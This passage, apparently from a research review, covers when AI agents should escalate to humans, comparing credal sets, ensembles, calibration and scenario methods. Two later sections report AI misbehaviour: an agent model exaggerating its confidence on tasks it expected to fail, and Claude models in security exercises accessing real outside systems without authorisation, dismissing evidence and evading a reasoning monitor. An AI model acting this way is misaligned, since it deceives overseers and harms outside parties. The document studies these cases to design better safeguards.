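In 2008, Giorgio Corani and Marco Zaffalon published an influential early classifier of this kind. An ordinary "naive Bayes" classifier starts from a single prior, meaning one assignment of initial probabilities, and updates it on the data. Theirs started from many priors and returned a single class only if all of them led to it, and otherwise returned several. The ordinary classifier was considerably less accurate on the cases where theirs returned several classes, so their method did identify hard cases. But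 many of the same cases might also be identified by the low probability an ordinary classifier gives its chosen class.

Researchers who use neural networks usually get a range from an ensemble, a group of models trained slightly differently. They can average the models' predictions or keep the lowest and highest as bounds. In 2021, Shaker and Hüllermeier compared the two approaches on classification with an option to reject. The made-up example below shows how the approaches can disagree about two outages.

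| | Five models' probabilities that the fix will work | Average | Width of the range | Total distance from the middle value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage A | 60%, 88%, 90%, 91%, 92% | 84% | 32 points | 35 points |
| Outage B | 76%, 77%, 88%, 98%, 99% | 88% | 23 points | 44 points |

With a threshold of 75%, an agent that uses the average applies the fix in both outages. An agent that uses the lower probability escalates outage A because one model dissents. A is also the more uncertain case when measured by width, but B is more uncertain when measured by total distance, which takes all five models into account. Which measure is better depends on how often a lone dissenter is right.

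### The same predictions, summarised two ways

Comparing sets of probabilities with distributions is hard if each method uses its own model, because one method may score higher only because its model is better. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by building both from the same predictions. The study used six kinds of ensemble or similar model, each giving 4 to 10 predictions per image, and trained each kind 10 times. The distribution gave every prediction equal weight, while the set kept only the lowest and highest probability of each class. The study then calculated an uncertainty score from each in three ways and compared the scores on 14 benchmarks.

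Six benchmarks used accuracy-rejection curves. The other eight tested whether the score was higher for unfamiliar inputs, such as a photo of a house number shown to a model trained on animals and vehicles. They measured the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the best of the three scores for each summary on eight of the benchmarks.

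| Benchmark | Equal weights | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| *Choosing what to reject* | | |
| Tissue images, familiar scanners | 0.9633 | 0.9633 |
| Tissue images, new scanners | 0.9683 | 0.9680 |
| Ships | 0.9904 | 0.9903 |
| Animals and vehicles | 0.9823 | 0.9822 |
| *Spotting unfamiliar inputs* | | |
| Ships from other collections | 0.8822 | 0.8856 |
| Ships in degraded images | 0.8512 | 0.8561 |
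| House numbers | 0.8174 | 0.8303 |
| Clothing | 0.8731 | 0.8801 |

The credal set and the equal-weight summary never differed by more than 0.0003 at choosing what to reject. The credal set's best score for spotting unfamiliar inputs was higher on all four benchmarks here, and by 0.004 to 0.018 on the four not shown. Still, Wang and colleagues conclude that neither summary is uniformly better, because the result depends on the measure used to turn a summary into a score. With one popular measure, the credal set scored only 0.793 on the degraded ship images, below all three scores from the equal-weight summary.

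The second row of the table is the most relevant to an agent in a new environment. The models were trained on images from three Dutch hospitals that used one make of scanner, and this benchmark used images from two hospitals with other makes. The credal set was no better at finding the resulting errors. An unfamiliar setting is therefore not enough on its own to make the credal set better at picking cases to escalate.

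The differences are small partly because both summaries come from the same predictions, so they tend to reject similar cases, and because the models were already accurate enough to leave little room for improvement. All six scores in the study measure disagreement among the predictions. The study doesn't compare them with the probability of the most likely class, which an ordinary threshold uses, and that is the comparison that matters most for a trigger.

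### A single model against 23 alternatives

Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) include that missing baseline in *probly*, a software package for measuring uncertainty. They compared a single ordinary image classifier with 23 other methods on ImageNet, a standard collection of photos in 1,000 classes. Six of the 23 were better than the single classifier at choosing what to reject, two tied with it and 15 were worse. The table shows the single classifier, a deep ensemble (several separately trained networks) and the "credal wrapper", which turns such an ensemble's predictions into probability ranges.

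| | Choosing what to reject | Spotting objects similar to the known classes | Spotting very different images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 |

In the first column, the ensemble made about eight fewer errors per thousand cases kept than the single model, averaged over all rejection rates. The wrapper lost more than half of that advantage.

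The last column matters more in practice than it may seem. Suppose the uncertainty scores for familiar and unfamiliar images follow two bell curves of equal width. A trigger that escalated 20% of familiar images would catch about 60% of the very different ones with the single model, 67% with the ensemble and 69% with the credal wrapper. Most of the improvement comes from having several models, and only a little from keeping their predictions as a range. But for objects that resemble the known classes, most of it comes from the range.

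Hofman and colleagues also used different scores for the two tasks. To choose what to reject, they used total uncertainty, which includes any randomness in the cases themselves. To spot unfamiliar images, they used only the part due to the model's lack of knowledge, usually measured by disagreement among models. Disagreement can't be measured with a single model, so some of the single model's disadvantage comes from lacking the right kind of score. A trigger could combine the two by escalating a case if the average probability is too low or the disagreement is too high.

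An agent can also learn from the cases it escalates, because a person supplies the answer. Hofman and colleagues tested this by having each method choose which examples a person should label next. On one data set, a single model averaged 89.0% accuracy over the course of training when it chose the examples where its top two classes were closest. The same model averaged 87.5% with randomly chosen examples, and the credal wrapper averaged only 85.8%, even with the better of its two scores. On a set of small photos, ensembles and credal methods did better than the single model, but mainly because several networks predict better than one.

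### Five versions of a language model

These classifiers choose from a fixed list of classes, whereas a language model can phrase one answer in many ways. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) adapted credal sets to this problem. They used three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. For each model, they trained five adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust a model without changing its original weights. The adapters differed in their settings and training examples, so each represented a reasonable way to fine-tune the same model.

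Each of the five adapters gives every candidate answer a probability, and the lowest and highest probabilities for an answer become its bounds. The system commits to an answer only if that answer's lower bound is above the upper bound of every other answer (interval dominance). Otherwise, it presents all the answers that no other answer dominates, which an agent could pass on to a person.

In one example, a passage about Diwali says that families prepare special holiday meals, and the question is what they make for the festival. The five adapters gave the opening word "special" probabilities from 3% to 94%, because some favored "Special" instead. A rule based only on the first word would not have committed. The system therefore also writes out complete answers and uses every adapter to check whether they mean the same thing. Here all five answers did, and their combined probability ranged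 from 78% to 87% across the adapters, so the system committed to the right answer. As a precaution, it adds the probability of any answers it didn't write out to every upper bound.

The researchers tested the rule on two sets of four-option science questions, OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge, and two sets of open questions, CoQA and TriviaQA. CoQA questions are about a supplied passage, and TriviaQA questions are about facts, with or without a passage. On CoQA, the researchers also replaced the passage with one that didn't support the answer.

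| Model | Commits with the right passage | Accuracy when it commits | Commits with the wrong passage | Accuracy when it commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.4% | 95% | 3.6% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.6% | 96% | 3.6% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.8% | 91% | 7.6% | 32% |

With the right passage, the models would have been 74–78% accurate if they had always given their best answer, so the rule does select questions that they can answer. But the same five adapters, averaged in the ordinary way, would have been about as accurate if they had answered the same share of questions.

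When both methods had to answer 80% of the open questions, ranking by the lower probability gave higher accuracy than ranking by the average's uncertainty in five of nine combinations of model and question set. The differences ranged from 8 points better to 4.5 points worse. Each comparison uses 200 answered questions, so the half-point lead with Gemma on CoQA is a single question. The comparison favours the credal method, because its score used complete answers grouped by meaning, while the average's score used only the first word or part of a word. Some of the credal method's lead may come from this grouping.

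### A threshold in disguise

On 2,241 of 2,250 questions, Manchingal and colleagues' rule made the same decision as committing whenever the lower probability was at least 50%, although they present the absence of a threshold as an advantage because nobody has to tune one. If every adapter gives one answer more than half of its probability, that answer must dominate, because no adapter can give another answer more than half. An answer can also dominate without getting more than half from every adapter, but that almost never happened here.

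Chow's formula gives a threshold of 50% only if an error is exactly twice as bad as asking a question. If an error were five times as bad, the threshold would be 80%, and the three models would have answered only 14–18% of the CoQA questions that came with the right passage, all of them correctly. The rule doesn't take this ratio into account, but the researchers also offer a version that does, which is the threshold on the lower probability described earlier.

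The rule can also be far too cautious. On TriviaQA with the correct passage, the models' best answers were right 76–86% of the time, but the system committed to an answer on only 1–6% of questions. One adapter had learned to write answers in lower case while the others used capitals, and the search left about 80% of the probability on answers it never wrote out. An agent with this trigger would have woken the engineer for almost everything because its models capitalized answers differently.

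### When the evidence is wrong

When the passage was wrong, the system stopped answering more than three quarters of the questions it would otherwise have answered, even though nobody told it that anything had changed. This is the table's most encouraging result, but using five adapters explains most of the drop, and the bounds explain a few points at most. Manchingal and colleagues compared the credal rule with an ordinary ensemble that averages the adapters, setting its cut-off so that both answered the same number of questions with the right passage. With the wrong passage, the ensemble answered at most 8% of questions. It answered more than the credal rule on Llama and more than twice as many on Gemma, but not more on Qwen.

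The researchers also compared several scores taken from the adapters' first-word probabilities, which removes the advantage of grouping answers by meaning. Across two question sets with three models each, the width of the ranges detected wrong passages better than the average's uncertainty did in only two of six cases. The lower probability also beat the average in two cases. Its largest lead was on TriviaQA with Gemma, where it scored 0.888 compared with 0.683 for the average, but on CoQA with Qwen it scored 0.691 compared with 0.797.

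Most of the answers the rule still gave were wrong. Out of 250 questions with the wrong passage, Llama gave 7 wrong answers, Gemma 6 and Qwen 13. All five adapters share an underlying model, so an error from that model, or a false statement that all five accept, can produce complete agreement. For example, five such adapters in an agent could all misread what an access token allows the agent to change. The range would then be narrow, and neither the average nor the lower probability would trigger an escalation.

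There is other evidence that ranges from ensembles are too narrow. Manchingal and colleagues sorted the answers to the four-option questions into 30 groups by confidence. The observed accuracy fell inside the average range in 24 groups and below the lower bound in the other six. Five of those six were on ARC-Challenge, which the adapters had not trained on. The lower bound was therefore least trustworthy on new material, and an agent would need it most there.

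Hofman and colleagues checked some credal sets against the votes of human experts. For microscope images of mouse bone, the sets contained the experts' distribution of votes in only 2–5% of cases. This test is very strict, because if all the experts chose the same class, their distribution gives it 100%, and a range of 96% to 99% for that class counts as a miss. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat the lowest of a few models' predictions as the lowest probability that the evidence allows.

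Adding models can only widen the range. In one of Manchingal and colleagues' tests, Llama committed to a first word on 39% of questions with two adapters and 27% with five. A designer could make an agent more cautious by adding models, but raising the threshold would take less computation. The credal system also took at least 12 seconds per CoQA question, compared with 2 or 3 for a method that samples answers from one model.

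### A test of what the width adds

These experiments give little reason to replace a good average probability with a range when the cases resemble the training data, because the average ranks nearly the same cases highest. When the inputs are unfamiliar, disagreement among models carries extra information, and an agent that ignored it would miss some cases it should escalate. A range can record that disagreement, but an ordinary ensemble captures much of the same information. The range helps least when the models share a mistake or disagree about something irrelevant.

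A fairer test would give two triggers the same predictions. One would use past cases to turn the models' average into a calibrated probability of being right, and the other would do the same with both the average and the width of the range. If the width contains useful information, the second trigger's probabilities should be more accurate on new cases. The researchers would need to leave whole types of fault out of the past cases, because a random split would test only familiar faults. They should also try a third trigger that uses the average and the standard deviation, to see whether the extremes matter or any measure of disagreement would work as well.

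Both triggers should escalate the same number of cases, so that the comparison depends only on the cases where they disagree. Suppose each escalates 200 of 1,000 outages and they agree on 160, so each escalates 40 that the other doesn't. If the agent would have been wrong in half of the cases that only the second trigger escalated, and in 30% of those that only the first did, the researchers would need just over 90 such cases from each trigger to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That takes about 2,300 outages with known correct actions, which is more than most companies have on record, but a simulated environment could produce that many. At least one version of the test should also use models from different developers, since five adapters on one model can't show whether a more varied group would avoid the shared errors.

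## Do an agent's probabilities stay reliable on long and unfamiliar tasks?

The models in those tests answered separate questions, so a mistake on one didn't affect the next. An agent repairing a service may take dozens of steps, each of which depends on earlier ones, and it has to predict whether the whole task will succeed.

The chance that two steps both succeed depends on whether their failures tend to occur together. Suppose an agent correctly gives the diagnosis and the fix in a repair a 90% chance of success each. The chance that both succeed is 81% if their failures are independent, but 90% if they always coincide, for example because both steps depend on the same misleading log file. If the agent needs at least an 85% chance of success to act, it should escalate if the failures are independent and act if they coincide. Its confidence in each step is perfectly calibrated either way,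 so calibration at each step isn't enough to determine whether it should escalate.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the general formula. If the steps succeed with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their outcomes, then

chance that both succeed = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

For the repair, this is 0.81 + 0.09*ρ*. With more than two steps, the correlations between pairs are not enough to determine the chance that every step succeeds. An exact calculation multiplies each step's chance of success given that all the earlier steps succeeded, but an agent can learn those chances only from records of many complete runs. The calculation also assumes that one failed step ruins the task, which is wrong for an agent that notices a mistake and tries again.

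Lin and colleagues tested agents in ALFWorld, a simulated household where a built-in planner can detect whether each step moves the agent further from its goal. One model had a 62% chance of getting through 20 steps without such a mistake, but multiplying the success rates of the separate steps, which ignores the correlation between them, gave only 49%. An agent that multiplied in this way would underestimate its chances and ask for help too often.

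Multiplying the agent's own confidence figures can produce a larger error in the opposite direction. Suppose an agent says it is 95% sure of each of four independent answers but is right only 75% of the time. Multiplying its figures gives an 81% chance that all four are right, when the true chance is 32%. In Lin and colleagues' experiment with chains of four questions, the average calibration error grew from 16–20 points per question to 36–53 points for the whole chain.

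### Confidence over 50 steps

An agent can instead estimate the chance that the whole task will succeed and update that estimate as it works. Lin and colleagues asked four models for this estimate at every step. Two answered 300 questions that required looking things up, with a limit of six steps. The other two did household tasks with a limit of 50 steps.

| Model | Task | Success rate | Early estimates minus actual success | Late estimates minus actual success |
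|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | questions | 66% | −10 points | +29 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | questions | 72% | +25 points | +61 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | household | 51% | −12 points | +42 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | household | 32% | +30 points | +83 points |

All four models became more overconfident as the task went on, although Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 estimates. Successful runs tend to finish early, so the runs that continue close to the limit are mostly going badly, and the models didn't lower their estimates enough to reflect this. Llama's late estimates must have averaged at least 83%, while at most 17% of those runs succeeded. If Llama had escalated only when its estimate fell below 75%, it would usually have carried on.

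Combining the estimates from all steps hides this problem. Qwen2.5-32B had an overall calibration error of 12.5 points, which mixed early underconfidence with late overconfidence. Applying a single correction to all its estimates cut the overall error to 2.8 points but hardly changed the late errors. A company that checked only that overall figure would think its agent was well calibrated.

The researchers also compared the models' estimates with a forecast based only on the step number. On the household tasks, this forecast did better than either model's estimates on all three measures. Llama's estimates were worse than chance at telling successful runs from failed ones, since an estimate from a successful run was higher than one from a failed run only 29% of the time. Gemini's estimates separated successes from failures better than the step number did, but they were much worse calibrated.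 For Qwen2.5-32B, the comparison was inconclusive.

Three of the four are small or mid-sized open models. Lin and colleagues included Gemini 3.1 Pro, which they describe as a frontier model, to check whether their findings held only for a mid-sized model, but they don't claim that the results apply to agents in general. Still, the results suggest an easy addition to any trigger: escalate when a task has taken much longer than similar tasks usually do. This won't catch a sudden mistake. When the two household agents first went wrong, they gave the mistaken action an average confidence of about 85%, and only 8–10% of those runs went on to succeed.

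### Using only the order of the scores

A trigger doesn't have to treat a confidence score as a probability. *LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a small model operates a computer and hands difficult tasks to a larger one. At each step, the system compares the small model's internal state with its states during past successes and failures. The closer the state is to those from failures, the higher the uncertainty score. A score of 4 indicates only more uncertainty than a score of 3, not a specific probability of failure.

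The designer chooses what share of tasks to hand over, and the system sets its cut-offs by ranking the scores from past tasks. The researchers aimed to hand over 25% of tasks at the start and a third of the rest later, or 50% in total. They ranked each task by its highest score at any step, because a single high score is enough to trigger a handover. Ignoring this would cause far too many interruptions, since a trigger that fired by mistake at 1% of steps, independently each time, would interrupt about 39% of 50-step tasks.

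On 262 computer tasks, four small models succeeded 37–52% of the time alone and 66–74% of the time with LEASH, which hands some tasks to a larger model. Handing over the same share of tasks at random was 7–12 points worse. One small model with LEASH did slightly better than the larger model, Claude Opus 5, did when used for every task (73.7% against 72.9%), and cost 19% less. With LEASH, the small model also keeps checking the larger one after the handover. Without this checking, success fell from 73.7% to 67.9%, so roughly half of that small model's 12-point lead over random handover may come from the checking rather than from choosing the right tasks.

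Uniform overconfidence doesn't affect ranking, because adding 20 points to every confidence figure leaves the order unchanged. But overconfidence late in a run can place a failing run at step 40 above a promising one at step 3. Ranking also doesn't account for the harm errors cause. If errors became ten times as harmful, LEASH would still hand over about half of its tasks until somebody changed the target.

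The actual shares only approximated the target, ranging from 43% to 64%. This matters more when the tasks go to an engineer who has planned to be paged 50 times and is paged 64 times. Wang and colleagues also note that the score estimates the small model's risk of failure, not the benefit of handing the task over. A task that is too hard for both models will still get a high score.

### Cases unlike the training data

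Learning to defer accounts for how much better the expert would be, but it learns this from past cases. In *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) propose changing the deferral policy when a case looks unfamiliar. Pearson (2024) explains two ways to do this in an earlier thesis with the same title.

One method is to move the model's confidence towards 50% for cases unlike its training data, by multiplying its log-odds by a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose the model's confidence is 90% and its estimate of the expert's accuracy is 95%. If an error is ten times as bad as a question, the model should defer only when the expert's advantage is more than 10 points, so 5 points isn't enough. In an unusual case with a weight of 0.25, the model's confidence falls to 63%. The estimate for the expert moves towards the expert's average accuracy instead.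 If that average is 80%, the new estimate is about 86%, which is 23 points above the model's confidence, so the model should defer.

The other method sends a case straight to a person if it doesn't resemble any known class, such as a transaction that looks like neither typical fraud nor typical honest behaviour. It uses learning to defer for all other cases.

Pearson and colleagues report that both methods beat the best existing ones in fraud detection and improved calibration. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) similarly finds, using a large eye-clinic dataset, that estimates of a model's uncertainty may be a promising basis for deferral. But the rule that decides when to defer can also be wrong, so *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* gives that rule its own measure of uncertainty.

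These methods help only if an unfamiliar case looks unfamiliar. A new fault that produces ordinary error messages would get a weight near 1. Pearson's adjustment also assumes that experts do about as well on unfamiliar cases as on average, which may be too optimistic. The assumption is reasonable for an engineer who can investigate further, but less so for one who sees only what the agent sees.

### Confidence lost or misreported on the way

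Many agents consist of several components, and a good estimate from one of them may never reach the trigger. Suppose one component estimates a 55% chance that a fault is a known one but passes on only the words "known fault". The next component gives its fix a 95% chance of working on known faults, so it reports 95% and applies the fix. If the fix works only on known faults, the true chance of success is about 52%.

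A component that was nearly undecided can send exactly the same command as one that was almost certain, and a well-formed command looks reliable. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, call this problem "confidence laundering". In their experiments, passing on a signal of uncertainty made later components less overconfident in every model tested. They think a single number is often not enough, because it doesn't show whether the doubt comes from weak evidence, an ambiguous request or a poor choice of tool, which each call for a different response.

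An agent may also have a reason to misreport its confidence. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an agent that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task, whether or not it succeeds. The paper proves that honest reporting is not an equilibrium, meaning that the agent could gain by misreporting. If users believed every report, they would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck, so the agent could exaggerate its confidence without damaging its reputation.

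The researchers then had a language model play the agent and told the model its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. A company probably wouldn't pay its agent per task, but training that rewards finished work and penalises questions could create a similar incentive.

Arghal and colleagues calculate that the model's reporting would eliminate 68% of the gains from delegation. A user who knows that the model exaggerates can recover some of this loss by discounting its reports, but about 71% of it is unrecoverable because the model gives the same report for tasks it will probably complete and tasks it will probably fail. This is a reason to base a trigger on something other than the agent's report, such as the step number or the internal states that LEASH uses.

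### A real target mistaken for a simulation

So far, the agent has known what kind of situation it was in. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes four incidents in which the agent did not. During security exercises, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to it.

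Anthropic was most concerned about the incident involving Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic later showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run separately, and they judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly recognised such signs in about 1% of its actions and usually treated them as proof of how elaborate the simulation was. Anthropic used language models to classify most of these responses, so the percentages are uncertain, but the difference is too large to be explained by classification errors.

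Anthropic also paused copies of the run and asked the model about its situation. At one point, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was continuing despite that risk, with nothing else changed, it lowered the figure to 1–2% or less.

Even these poor estimates would have been enough for a sensible trigger. If harming a real company is 1,000 times as bad as asking a question, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a real target is above 0.1%, and the model's answers of 5% and 1% both far exceed that. But in 56% of the cases where the model admitted some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it went back to claiming that the environment was certainly simulated. That claim puts the chance of a real target at zero, so the agent would not ask under this rule, however severe the harm.

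More accurate beliefs might not have been enough either. When Anthropic added signs at one point in the run that the target was real, the share of responses in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. A trigger therefore has to control what the agent does, not just give it a number to consider. According to Anthropic, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed this incident, because the monitor concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated.

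### Better calibration or a list of scenarios

A defender of probabilities can reply that most of these agents were badly calibrated, and that better calibration would solve the problem. A designer could correct early and late estimates separately, lower the agent's confidence in unfamiliar cases, and pass the result from one component to the next. Some of this works. In the experiment with chains of four questions, a formula trained on past chains used the same confidence figures and removed most of the error that came from multiplying them.

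However, recalibration can't add information that the estimates lack. When Lin and colleagues recalibrated Llama's estimates for the household tasks, the corrected forecast was about 11% at almost every step. The calibration error fell to zero because 11% was also the average success rate across all the steps, but a nearly constant forecast couldn't help the agent choose which runs to escalate. If the agent had escalated whenever the forecast was below 75%, it would have escalated every run.

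Calibration also needs past cases. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or about one per 47,000 transcripts. A designer would have needed a very large number of earlier runs to estimate that risk.

Scenario methods don't need this estimate. If the list of scenarios includes "the target is real", with a loss 1,000 times that of asking, the agent should ask under both maximin and minimax regret. As long as the designer fixes the list beforehand, the model can't avoid asking by lowering a probability. But either rule would also make the agent ask in every exercise. At one question per transcript, people would have answered about 141,000 questions to prevent three incidents, although they could reduce the number by checking each environment once instead of each run.

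A list of scenarios can also handle steps that fail together. For example, a misleading log file would make both the diagnosis and the fix fail. If the list includes this as one scenario, nobody has to estimate the correlation between the two failures, but the designer still has to think of the scenario.

In the Anthropic incidents, the true scenario might well have been missing from the designer's list. The instructions said there was no internet access, and a designer who relied on them would have listed only simulated targets. Anthropic had never tested its models on an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation and reality. If the true scenario was missing, the scenario methods would have failed in the same case as the probabilities. A catch-all scenario such as "something else is going on" doesn't solve this, because the designer must give it a loss. If that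 loss is high, the agent always asks, and if it is low, the scenario has no effect.

In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed it to attack. A list with both real and simulated targets would still have missed the possibility that it had no permission. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was not allowed, the model went ahead much less often.

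Scenario methods also don't prevent information from being lost or misreported. If one component passes on only "known fault", the next component's list of scenarios will leave out the possibility of an unfamiliar fault. An agent that gains by acting can omit an inconvenient scenario as easily as it can exaggerate its confidence, so it shouldn't be the only one writing the list.

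## Can these triggers be built into a language-model agent?

If an agent shouldn't write its list of scenarios alone, that method needs outside help, and so do the others. The table shows what each method requires, with rough guesses of the costs for a single service.

| Input | Methods that need it | Who could supply it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | all | the agent, plus fixed ones such as paging | one model call per decision |
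| Losses | all | the company, from contracts and past outages | several hours of staff time |
| One probability | calibrated threshold, info-gap | the model, corrected against past cases | one call per decision, plus the past cases |
| Lower and upper probabilities | credal sets | one model or several | one to five calls per decision |
| Likely size of the error | info-gap | past cases | the same past cases |
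| Scenarios | robustness, maximin, regret | engineers, incident records and models | a day or two of engineers' time |
| Limit on losses | robustness, info-gap | the company | one meeting |

Losses can take more model calls to estimate than any other input. With two options and ten scenarios, there are 20 losses to estimate. An agent that made a separate call for each loss at every step of a 50-step task would make 1,000 calls. If only five steps change something, checking just those would cut this to 100. A single call could estimate all 20 losses, but then one misunderstanding could distort every estimate.

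It would be easier for the company to assign a loss in advance to each action on each system, such as 5 for restarting a test server and 10,000 for deleting a live database. The agent would then only have to look up the loss, but it would find the wrong figure if it was mistaken about which system it was changing.

### Asking a closed model for a range

The credal system that Manchingal and colleagues built needs access to a model's weights, which companies that rent a model don't have. Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM’s Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, get a range by asking the model for it. For each possible answer, they prompt the model for the lowest plausible probability and the highest defensible one. The lower probabilities must add up to no more than 1, and a program repeats the prompt until they do.

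Suppose an agent gives a known fault a probability of 0.3 to 0.8 and an unfamiliar one 0.2 to 0.7. The lower probabilities add up to 0.5, which leaves half of the total probability unassigned. Yang and colleagues use this remainder to measure the model's lack of knowledge about a question as a whole. For a single answer, they use the width of its probability range.

They first tested the prompt on puzzles in which GPT-5-mini had to work out a rule for scrambling words from examples. Random lower-case letters in the examples made several answers acceptable. When the researchers added more of these letters, the model's ordinary stated uncertainty rose but its ranges stayed about as wide. When they added more examples, the model made fewer errors and its ranges narrowed, but its ordinary uncertainty stayed high. If this holds for agents, an agent could ask someone who knows more about the fault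 when its range is wide, and ask the user what they meant when its range is narrow but its ordinary uncertainty is high.

The next test used real questions with one right answer each, 200 from each of three collections. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Questions | GPT-5, one number | GPT-5, range | Gemini 2.5 Pro, one number | Gemini 2.5 Pro, range |
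|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.859 | 0.862 | 0.733 | 0.786 |
| MAQA | 0.758 | 0.771 | 0.689 | 0.730 |
| AmbigQA | 0.776 | 0.771 | 0.669 | 0.713 |

The range prompt takes about as much compute as asking for one number. It improved Gemini's results by 4 to 5 points and made almost no difference to GPT-5's. Running the model five times and taking the lowest and highest answers gave GPT-5 its best result on all three collections, but Gemini did worse with this method than with the range prompt on all three.

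These scores measure only whether wrong answers tend to come with wider ranges. A trigger that compares the lower probability with Chow's threshold also needs that probability to be accurate, and a model that gives overconfident single probabilities can give overconfident bounds too. Correcting the bounds would require data from past cases, as it does for a single probability. Yang and colleagues also note that they tested mainly question answering, where the model's answers don't affect the next question.

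Another of their prompts might help with outcomes missing from the list. The model rates from 0 to 1 how plausible each answer is, then the chance that the right answer isn't listed. The ratings don't have to add up to 1, so an agent could give "known fault" a 1 and "something else" a 0.6. On average, this prompt ranked slightly above the prompt asking for one number and below the range prompt.

### Three decisions from one answer

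Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, studied Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that returns probabilities instead of text. Jev's probabilities are often far off when it has to choose between True and False, but much better when it rates the same statement on a ten-level scale. Porcedda argues that the forced choice discards the probability of a third answer, "uncertain", and restores it with a formula fitted to Jev's answers.

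In Porcedda's example, Jev gives a statement a 63.2% probability of being true. The formula turns this into 40% true, 36.7% uncertain and 23.3% false. Since the uncertain share could turn out true or false, the probability of truth lies between 40% and 76.7%. A wrong action has a loss of 100, and asking a person has a loss of 45.

| Probability used | Loss from acting as if true | Loss from acting as if false | Loss from asking | Decision |
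|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, 0.632 | 36.8 | 63.2 | 45 | act as if true |
| Corrected, 0.400 | 60 | 40 | 45 | act as if false |
| Range, worst case | 60 | 76.7 | 45 | ask |

One answer from the model therefore leads to three different actions, but the example doesn't show that asking was the best of them. If the corrected probability is right, the expected loss from asking is 5 higher than from acting as if the statement were false. With the losses in this example, asking has the lowest expected loss only when the true probability is between 45% and 55%.

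Porcedda's test questions were also written so that the true probabilities are known. One question, for example, is about an object drawn at random from 1,000, of which 800 are "zors". Porcedda could therefore have calculated each version's expected loss on all 365 questions to find out whether the range led to better decisions.

The paper instead reports how close each version comes to the true probability. The corrected number misses by 12 points on average and the range by only 7, but the range is 29 points wide on average, which makes it more likely to contain the true probability. Its lower end is the estimate from the ten-level scale, which is off by 11 points on average, and it extends only upwards from there. If that estimate were too low as often as too high, any long enough upward extension would cut the average miss to about 6 points, whether or not it reflected real uncertainty.

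### Letting a model write the scenarios

Nobody seems to have published a test of an agent that writes its own scenarios and then uses a robustness, info-gap or regret rule to decide when to escalate, so the case for using model-written scenarios in an escalation trigger is supported by argument rather than test results. The closest work on scenarios, such as *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty* (2026), is about helping groups of people build planning models.

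A model could at least suggest ways an action could go wrong, and engineers could delete the silly ones and add others from past incidents. They could then pair each scenario with a check that rules it out, much as flood planners pair each measure with something they can monitor. For example, the check for "this token can also change the live system" is to list the token's permissions. The agent would escalate if it couldn't rule out a scenario with a loss above the company's limit. The checks take one tool call per scenario.

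A long list of scenarios would make the agent escalate too often. Suppose each scenario has a check that wrongly fails to rule it out in 3% of harmless cases, independently of the other checks. An agent with ten checks would then escalate 26% of harmless cases, and one with 40 checks would escalate 70%. A model can easily write 40 scenarios, so engineers would have to delete most of them.

Regret has at least entered the testing of agents. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, use it to measure which missing facts an agent should ask about. They gave agents 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or assigning nurses, and hid some of the facts. A solver then calculated the value of each hidden fact:

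value = the lowest, over all plans, of max(loss if the fact holds, loss if it doesn't)

They measure each loss against the best plan for that case, so this is minimax regret. If one plan is best either way, the information is worth nothing and the agent has no reason to ask. In the outage example, learning whether the fault is known is worth 10, the largest regret from applying the fix. By this rule, a quick question would be worth asking if it added less than 10 to the loss, even though a full page would not be.

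The value of a fact depends on what else the agent knows. In one task, a vehicle has to return by 10:00 instead of 11:40. This fact has a value of 0.353 to an agent that knows none of the other hidden facts, but 0.007 to one that knows them all. A 25-minute limit on rides has no value on its own, but a value of 0.141 once the agent knows the other facts. An agent that valued questions one at a time could therefore skip one that mattered. It would also have to think of the possible facts itself, whereas the solver had the full list of them.

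### When agents ask and when they guess

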